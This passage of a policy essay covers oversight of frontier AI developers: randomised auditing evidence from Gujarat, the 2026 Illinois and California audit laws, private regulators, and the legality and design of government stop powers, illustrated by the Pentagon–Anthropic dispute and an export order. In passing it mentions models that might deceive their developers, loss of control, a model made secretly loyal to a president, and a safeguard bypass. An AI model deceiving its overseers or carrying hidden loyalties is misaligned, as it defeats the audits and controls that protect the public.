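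The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20 per cent chance of a re-check;
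- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding auditors who were more honest.

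The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings varied. If the readings had followed a bell curve, that would have moved a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits might have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

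Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. They warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

### What would carry over to AI

A government could copy random assignment and central payment without agreeing on how to measure AI safety. But it would need enough qualified auditors, and some would have to withdraw because they had worked for the laboratory being audited. With only a handful of capable organisations, the draw might often include only one or two eligible auditors.

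The re-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. Two technicians can sample the same chimney a few weeks apart and compare the results. Some facts in an AI auditor's report can be re-checked in a similar way, such as whether staff ran the tests they had promised or how many security alerts went unanswered. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a model could deceive its developer, so paying auditors to match the second expert would reward them for guessing that expert's opinion.

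Random re-checks also deter an auditor less when it has few clients. In Gujarat, one audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one. An auditor with two AI laboratories as clients that falsified both reports would have only a 36 per cent chance. Because there are few frontier developers, a government could solve this by re-checking every audit, but the second team would have to come from the same small pool of experts.

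Random assignment and central payment would be the easiest changes to make in AI, but nobody has shown that they would have worked in Gujarat without the re-checks. They are still worth trying because they remove the company's power to dismiss an auditor over a bad report. Gujarat already had rotation, certification and the threat of losing a licence, and these had not kept its auditors honest.

### The audit laws of 2026

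In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

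The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days, and the report also goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. But much of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's own safety framework, so a developer that promises less will find it easier to pass. An auditor could also truthfully report that a developer had followed a poor plan.

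California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Neither requires developers to be audited. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, who must register with a state agency before they can sell audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not review their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit. The final version omits an earlier draft's ban on taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem.

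AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The auditor must give the report to the client, but AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. A laboratory could therefore keep an audit's critical findings to itself.

The other law, SB 813, creates an optional higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), clients may pay these auditors market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons including conflicts of interest and misleading reports. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies, so the audited industry will help write the criteria for its auditors.

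Developers have one legal reason to hire an auditor in California. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant, though not conclusive. After signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the timetable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that they must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, and that the auditor registry should open that year instead of in 2029.

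Newsom also convened four experts, who helped the state draw up stronger proposals in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would write baseline safety standards and licensed organisations would turn them into tests. The organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the experts want California to consider assigning the companies' auditors itself, which would bring it closer to the Gujarat experiment. In October, Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit now working inside Anthropic, had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

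| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, throughout development and use |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who approves the auditor? | Developer must find a qualified, independent one | State register; optional higher status | State licence |
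| What happens to a bad auditor? | Attorney general can penalise the developer for breaking the Act | State can remove it from the register | State can revoke its licence |
| What is the audit measured against? | The Act, including the developer's own framework | State law, and industry standards where they exist | State standards |
| Who sees the findings? | State officials; the public sees a redacted report | Developer | Regulators, unredacted |

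The November proposals are not law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to follow through on them. The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws but would prefer national rules, according to MLex (2026). A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationally and override state laws that impose new duties on the same subjects, but it has not advanced. BSA, a software industry group, objects that California is regulating auditors before the standards they need exist. BSA is right that the standards are immature, as the wording of AB 1405 shows. But auditors will probably learn what to test by doing audits, so a state that waited for finished standards might wait a long time.

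### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can both approve an AI company after doing very different amounts of work. One may have tested a single model and accepted the company's account of everything else, while the other searched the company's records and interviewed its staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

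The first level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require the auditor to have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably meets some of these requirements.

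AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet possible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. An auditor at a lower level may report that it found no sign of a hidden training run, but it cannot promise there was none. If legislators named a level in an audit law, a company could not comply by buying the cheapest kind of audit.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. They think some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. Under a yearly system like that of Illinois, a laboratory that releases a model every three months could replace the audited model several times before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of the systems in use and extra reviews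 after a major release or incident.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and might gain work if governments required more audits. This is a reason to get other opinions on how many audits the industry needs, though it doesn't undermine the case for labelling audits.

### Private regulators and the leniency problem

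Licensed companies could also do more of the regulator's job. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised California in November, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would buy the services of one of these regulators, which would set detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. The government would supervise the regulators instead of every AI company.

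Private regulators appeal because they could pay technical staff more than a ministry can and would have a reason to invent cheaper, better methods. A later proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), predicts that AI agents will let small teams do much more of this work. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the California bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped both provisions.

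One objection is that regulators who need clients will compete to be lenient. A laboratory facing a strict regulator can threaten to switch to another, as the Gujarat factories could. The early version of SB 813 would have made this more dangerous, because a certificate from a lenient regulator would also have helped protect the laboratory in court.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would set the public goals, and every private regulator would have to meet them to keep its licence. Regulators could compete only on cost and on how little their methods burdened the companies they regulated.

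Whether that reply works depends on how likely the government is to notice leniency and how much the private regulator has to lose. Suppose each client is worth $10 million to a regulator over several years, and a strict report carries a 50 per cent chance of losing that client. A strict report then costs the regulator an expected $5 million. A regulator with five clients would lose $50 million if the government revoked its licence, so leniency becomes the more expensive choice once the chance of that exceeds 10 per cent. A regulator with one client has only $10 million to lose, so the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. With so few frontier developers, some regulators would probably have only one or two clients. If the state assigned the clients, a strict report would cost the regulator nothing, and even a small chance of losing its licence would make leniency the more expensive choice.

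The harder problem is detecting when a private regulator is doing poor work. If one supervised self-driving cars, the government could count their crashes. But a few years without a catastrophe would reveal little about a regulator of frontier models, so the government would have to judge the quality of its work directly. That takes some of the expertise the government was trying to get from the regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their approach will not work in all circumstances.

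Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between laboratories and audit firms, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Such a body would need far fewer experts than a regulator that examined every laboratory itself, but it would still need enough to redo some audits from scratch, because an auditor's paperwork can be complete even when the audit was poor.

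## Keeping a power to stop that the state can use

None of the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can stop the work they examine, and an auditor who finds a serious flaw can only report it. The report will not have much effect unless some official has a stop power, the legal authority to halt or reverse a training run, a release or a use of a model. The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market, but Congress has not given any American agency a power written for this purpose.

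Officials need clear legal authority to stop a developer, because courts may overturn an order without it, but legal authority is not enough. If the only available order would close the company, officials will hesitate to issue it over a missed test. An order that takes six months to prepare is little use against a model that goes on sale next week, and a government that runs its air defences on a model may not dare to switch it off. A usable stop power is therefore lawful, graded, quick and safe for the state itself to use. Whether the state can safely use it depends less on the statute than on what other systems the state has bought.

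### The ladder of responses

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the standard account of graded powers in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts by persuading a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a formal warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, because they expected most cases to end there. Companies would listen to persuasion because they knew that harsher measures could follow.

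A regulator whose only penalty is very severe is a weak deterrent if officials rarely use it. Suppose a laboratory saves $50 million by skipping a safety test, and officials can only respond by closing it, which would cost it $10 billion. If they would do so in one such case in 1,000, the expected penalty is $10 million, so the laboratory skips the test. A $200 million fine that officials would impose half the time carries an expected penalty of $100 million, enough to deter the laboratory.

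For a frontier developer, the middle steps could include restricting a model to approved customers, switching off its ability to act on its own, or delaying the next release until the company fixes a flaw. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating step by step may be too slow when the risk is catastrophic. An AI regulator would need to be able to start at any step, and would need stronger evidence for harsher or longer measures.

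Credit Suisse shows how a regulator can have strong powers and still fail to change a company. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012, according to its December 2023 review of the collapse. Customers withdrew huge sums in late 2022 and again in March 2023, and on 19 March the government arranged a takeover by the bank's rival UBS.

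FINMA could restrict the bank's business or withdraw its licence, but it could not fine the bank and normally could not publish its proceedings. It therefore had few ways to penalise the bank for delay without risking a panic. The authorities had prepared a plan to restructure the bank, but feared that using it that March would spread the crisis to other banks.

FINMA used the review to ask for more powers, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised it for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. So part of the failure was FINMA's reluctance to use the powers it already had. During the takeover, it cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds, but a Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis to do so. FINMA appealed.

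### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government improvised two stop powers in 2026 and used both against Anthropic. The first grew out of a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to reconstruct much of what followed.

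- On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by 27 February.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused. Amodei said that officials had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, and also to force it to drop its limits under the Defense Production Act. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.
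- On 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth applied the label, told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.
- On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.
- On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different law.
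- On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation.
- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one.

The courts could reach different results because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product.

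*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the evidence for the government's actions as "slim". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that Judge Lin found the first supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court found no link between the second designation and Anthropic's public statements. In its view, Hegseth acted because the company refused a contract term.

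The appeals court also thought the Pentagon had reason to worry about relying on Claude. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and a senior Pentagon official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

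The Pentagon's concern applies even if Anthropic's motives are good, because a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

However, the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by ending the contract and buying another model. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked statute rather than ordinary procurement channels. That statute, FASCSA, is traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The designation removed Claude from military work but did not give the Pentagon the unrestricted version it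 had asked for. It also affected contractors that used Claude for their own Pentagon work. The government kept using its own version of Claude for a time, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) treats as a reason to doubt the claim of urgency. The continued use may equally show that Claude was hard to replace.

Anthropic could contest almost everything, but only after the ban. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, 16 days after the formal decision, and on 3 June it refused to reconsider. The appeals court ruled 206 days after the decision. It held that the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and failed to persuade him. If later courts follow that reasoning, officials will have little reason to give notice first.

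Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The most troubling part of the case for AI safety is that officials pressed a company to remove restrictions from its own product by using a power meant to keep dangerous products out.

The designation remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. The company petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre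 Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The second stop was much faster. In June, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It disabled both models for every customer, according to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

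On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to conditions that the government and Anthropic had negotiated, and the company began restoring access the next day. The restriction had lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic had published its proposals for regulating AI on 10 June, a few days before the order.

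Congress wrote the export laws to keep goods and technology from foreign countries and people. But officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. The order's literal wording let Americans keep using the models. They lost access only because Anthropic, presumably unable to sort its customers by nationality in an hour and a half, shut the models down for everyone. The order may also have locked out foreign engineers who could have helped repair the safeguards.

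Anthropic had little chance to contest the order. Officials had shown the company no evidence, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. Even if the company had a right of appeal, 90 minutes would have been too little time to use it. Anthropic complied, disputed the decision in public and negotiated.

If the danger was as serious as officials believed, acting within hours was sensible. The directive's weakness was that no rule required the government to show its evidence to a judge by a set date afterward. *License to model* adds that the government set up its voluntary review of new models at almost the same time.

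### What NASA cannot easily stop

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. NASA would need much longer to replace SpaceX, which has carried its astronauts to the International Space Station since 2020.

NASA traditionally paid contractors their costs plus a fee. In 2006 it began to fund private cargo spacecraft through agreements with fixed payments, which a company received only when it reached milestones such as a design review or a test flight. The company had to cover any overspending. NASA could also end an agreement cheaply. When one company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private money it had promised, NASA ended its agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. NASA used most of the rest to fund another company.

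The approach appears to have saved a lot of money. SpaceX spent about $390 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket and a smaller predecessor. In 2011 NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing Falcon 9 would have cost about $4 billion with the agency's traditional methods, or $1.7 billion with more commercial ones. Both estimates are for hypothetical projects, but even the lower one is more than four times what SpaceX spent.

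NASA tried to avoid depending on one supplier for crew flights. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had since agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the contract's fixed prices, partly to keep the company in the programme as a second supplier. This is the hold-up problem again, since NASA had little choice once it had only two candidates.

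Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and NASA sent it home empty. The two astronauts, who had planned to stay about a week, returned in SpaceX's Dragon capsule in March 2025, about nine months after launch. NASA had paid for a second supplier for a decade and still had no working substitute for Dragon. The only other way to reach the station was Russia's Soyuz.

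On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump suggested cancelling Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, but withdrew the threat within hours. Carrying it out would have cost SpaceX money and probably led to lawsuits, but suing SpaceX would not have given the government a way to get a crew to the International Space Station. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that administration officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

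Because SpaceX owns xAI, a government that wanted to stop one of xAI's models would be confronting the company that carries its astronauts.

### Making it affordable to stop

A government can prepare for the loss of a supplier before any dispute begins. Suppose a ministry loses $2 million for each day it works without its main AI model. If switching to another takes 180 days, a stop costs $360 million. If a second company's model is already running and the switch takes 10 days, a stop costs $20 million. Keeping the second model ready for $50 million a year is worth it if the yearly chance of a stop is above about 15 per cent, and may be worth it at a lower chance because the main supplier knows that the ministry can leave.

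A government can replace a frontier AI supplier more easily than a spaceflight supplier, because several laboratories sell models that can do similar work. Besides signing a contract with a second laboratory, a ministry must in advance test the model on its own tasks, approve it for secret material and practise the switch. The second model offers less protection if it runs on the same cloud provider's computers as the first, or has the same flaw that made officials want to stop the first.

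Step-in rights let a government, or an operator it chooses, take over a service when the supplier fails. The British government used such powers in March 2020 to take over Northern, a struggling train company, and the trains kept running with the same staff. It could take over the computers that run an AI model for public hospitals in the same way, provided enough engineers stayed. Step-in rights would be much less useful for developing the next model, because the laboratory's researchers could leave. The state takes over only one service, and only temporarily, so step-in rights differ from public ownership of the company.

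With escrow, a neutral party keeps a copy of what the customer needs and hands it over if certain events occur. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code. For an AI model, the copy would include the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software to run them. The state would also need suitable chips. The copy would go out of date within months and give thieves another target.

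Escrow would have addressed part of the Pentagon's fear, because Anthropic could not have withdrawn a copy of the model held by someone else. It would not have settled which uses the contract allowed, and the copy would still have refused whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse.

All these remedies require officials who can run and test a model themselves. Otherwise, the state may own a copy that it cannot start, or discover during an emergency that its second supplier's model fails at the task. A small technical team that practises a full switch to the backup once a year would find such problems early.

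### Clearance before release

By late June, American laboratories were in practice asking permission to release their most powerful models, although no law required it. Kutler and Weldon report that OpenAI received clearance on 26 June for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sam Altman said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proposals for a formal process earlier that month.

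OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, eventually be required to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

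Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let a government agency seek to block a model's release or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It addresses biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this approach to how the FAA treats aircraft.

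| | June executive order | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an outside evaluation? | No | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Yes, regularly |
| Who evaluates? | Government | CAISI | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No | Yes, after a listed violation |
| Can it restrict a model already in use? | No | No | In extreme cases |
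| What if the evaluation is unfinished? | Developer may release | Developer may release after the deadline | Missing a required evaluation is a violation |

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's scheme in June. Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Publicity and lawsuits may discipline a company over ordinary harms, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan's paper has the same title as OpenAI's and criticises only that proposal. She calls Anthropic's a "sharply different answer" and planned to review it separately.

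Khan objects most strongly to the deadline. Suppose CAISI has two teams, and each needs the full 30 days allowed to evaluate one model. If three companies submit models on the same day, the third model goes on sale unexamined. The requirement is weakest when many powerful models arrive together. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Another 30 days would be enough in this example, though a larger queue would need more staff. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, but Khan expects the shortage of experts to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

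OpenAI has a serious reason for withholding the power to block, which is to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Khan accepts that aim as legitimate, though she thinks pursuing it meaningfully reduces safety.

Anthropic tries to limit the same danger by restricting when the agency may act. The agency could seek remedies if a developer failed to publish a required report, used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Under one option, called "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

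That option would have made the June order difficult, because officials would have had to persuade an evaluator that Fable 5 was dangerous before they could act. If the information was secret, the evaluator might not have been allowed to see it. An agency needs some power to act briefly on its own evidence, and a judge should examine that evidence soon afterwards. Anthropic's paper suggests a similar arrangement as another option, in which an emergency measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

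Neither proposal clearly lets officials halt a training run or an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Guarding against political use

Officials can abuse a power to stop a company without using it. In 1972 President Nixon, angry at the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate, remarked in private that the paper's owner would have to renew its television licences. Some of his associates soon joined challenges to the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept the licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at more than $1 million. An AI laboratory that needed clearance every few months would face the same pressure more often.

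Published triggers would make this harder by telling everyone in advance what justifies an order. The triggers have to be narrow. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk, since the court's reading of "manipulate" doesn't require malice. A trigger for AI could instead specify a capability, a test result and the missing safeguard.

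Officials should also give written reasons with the order, so that they cannot substitute a better explanation later. If the evidence is secret, a judge with clearance can see all of it and the company can have a summary.

A time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken stop and lets officials act on weaker evidence. If each day of delay costs a company of Anthropic's size about $37 million, a 14-day stop costs about $520 million, and a 206-day stop, as long as Anthropic waited for the appeals court's ruling, costs about $7.7 billion. If the stop would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion, the short stop is worth its cost to the company when the chance of that disaster is above about 1 per cent, and the long one when it is above about 15 per cent. Counting customers' losses would raise both thresholds. The law could therefore let an official order a two-week stop on reasonable suspicion,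 but require much stronger proof before a judge extended it.

The right to appeal protects a developer less if judges nearly always defer to the government. In April the appeals court gave more weight to the military's needs during a conflict than to the harm to Anthropic, which it described as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Congress could tell courts how closely to examine a stop order and require a ruling within weeks.

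Congress should also receive each order and the reasons for it, along with a yearly count of orders against each company. EFF, a digital rights group, complains that the government has repeatedly singled out one AI company. Comparing how officials treated models with similar capabilities would help show whether that was favouritism or a response to greater danger. Anthropic's framework would forbid the agency to treat developers differently on unrelated grounds, but this rule would be hard to enforce without such records.

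Some critics think a strong stop power is too dangerous to create. A president could delay the models of companies that criticised him and let a friendly laboratory move ahead. He could demand a political favour in return for clearance, perhaps even a model secretly loyal to him. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warns that arbitrary and unexplained export controls will make companies hold back useful models. The Cairo Review says customers who fear Washington's intervention may turn to open models that American officials cannot switch off, particularly Chinese ones.

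But the government already has such a power and used it twice in 2026, under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Without a law written for this purpose, officials would still rely on those laws, which are broad and hard to contest. A narrower power, with a deadline and review by a judge, would be safer for both the laboratories and the public.

This reply is convincing only if the new power replaces the old ones. Otherwise, an official who could not meet the new law's standard of proof could use export controls or a supply chain label instead. Congress would need to make the new law the only way to stop an American company from releasing a model on the grounds that it is dangerous. It would also need to bar the use of supply chain labels to punish a company for refusing a contract term. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked.

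## Holding leaders and boards to account, and replacing them

A stop order can take a model off the market, but the people who released it will still decide when to release the next one. If they keep misjudging or hiding dangers, someone needs the power to question, discipline and eventually replace them, and the work has to be able to continue after they leave. Governments have found this difficult even when they employed the leader themselves.

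### Rickover and the office he left behind

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology. If a senior admiral opposed something he wanted, he could often pursue it as a civilian official instead.

The Navy almost forced Hyman Rickover out in 1953. Two selection boards had declined to promote him to rear admiral, and the Navy's rules required him to retire that year if he wasn't promoted. His supporters in Congress protested that the Navy was about to lose the man building its first nuclear submarine, and a Senate committee held up the promotions of dozens of other officers. The Navy secretary then told a new board to choose an engineer with experience of nuclear propulsion, which all but ensured Rickover's promotion.

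After Rickover reached retirement age in 1964, successive administrations kept him on for two years at a time. In theory, each had regular chances to replace him, but he had more friends in Congress than most of his superiors did. In 1974 his allies passed a law that made nuclear power the default for the Navy's major warships, although many officials thought it too expensive.

Rickover oversaw his contractors much more strictly than anyone oversaw him. He posted representatives at shipyards, laboratories and reactor sites who reported directly to him, so a yard's managers could not tone down bad news before it reached him. Captains of nuclear ships also wrote to him about their reactors. He interviewed the officers who would run the reactors and went on the first sea trials of almost every nuclear submarine.

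The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident, whereas accidents involving Soviet submarine reactors killed sailors in 1961, 1968 and 1985. Rickover's methods probably explain some of the difference, though the two countries' industries also differed in many other ways. Two American nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, killing 228 men, but the Navy did not blame either reactor. The reactor on one of them, *Thresher*, had probably shut down as the crew tried to surface, however, and Rickover's staff later changed the procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

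John Lehman, who became Navy secretary in 1981, persuaded President Reagan not to extend Rickover's service again. Lehman thought Rickover was too old for the job and blamed him for a test in July 1981 in which a new submarine had briefly gone out of control. Rickover left on 31 January 1982, aged 82. In 1985 Lehman censured him for having accepted more than $67,000 in gifts over 16 years, including jewellery for his wife, from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme. Nobody had stopped the gifts while he was in office. Rickover said they had never influenced him, and he had publicly accused the company of overcharging.

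The day after Rickover left, Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which kept the powers of Rickover's office and set rules for whoever held it:

- One person heads the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's part of it.
- The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, and the president must approve the appointment.
- The term is eight years, and the two departments' secretaries can shorten or extend it only if they both agree.
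- The director has direct access to both secretaries and is responsible for the safety of the reactors.

Congress wrote the order into law in 1984, so a later president could not simply revoke it. By early 2024 six more directors had served and left, after an average of seven years each, compared with Rickover's 33. The safety record continued, which is reasonable evidence that it had come to depend on the organisation more than on him.

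An eight-year term can also protect a mediocre director, especially if the two secretaries disagree. But it outlasts a single presidential term, which makes it harder to push a director out for an unwelcome finding. CAISI, the American AI testing centre that lost two directors in 2026, would benefit from similar protection.

### Oppenheimer's security hearing

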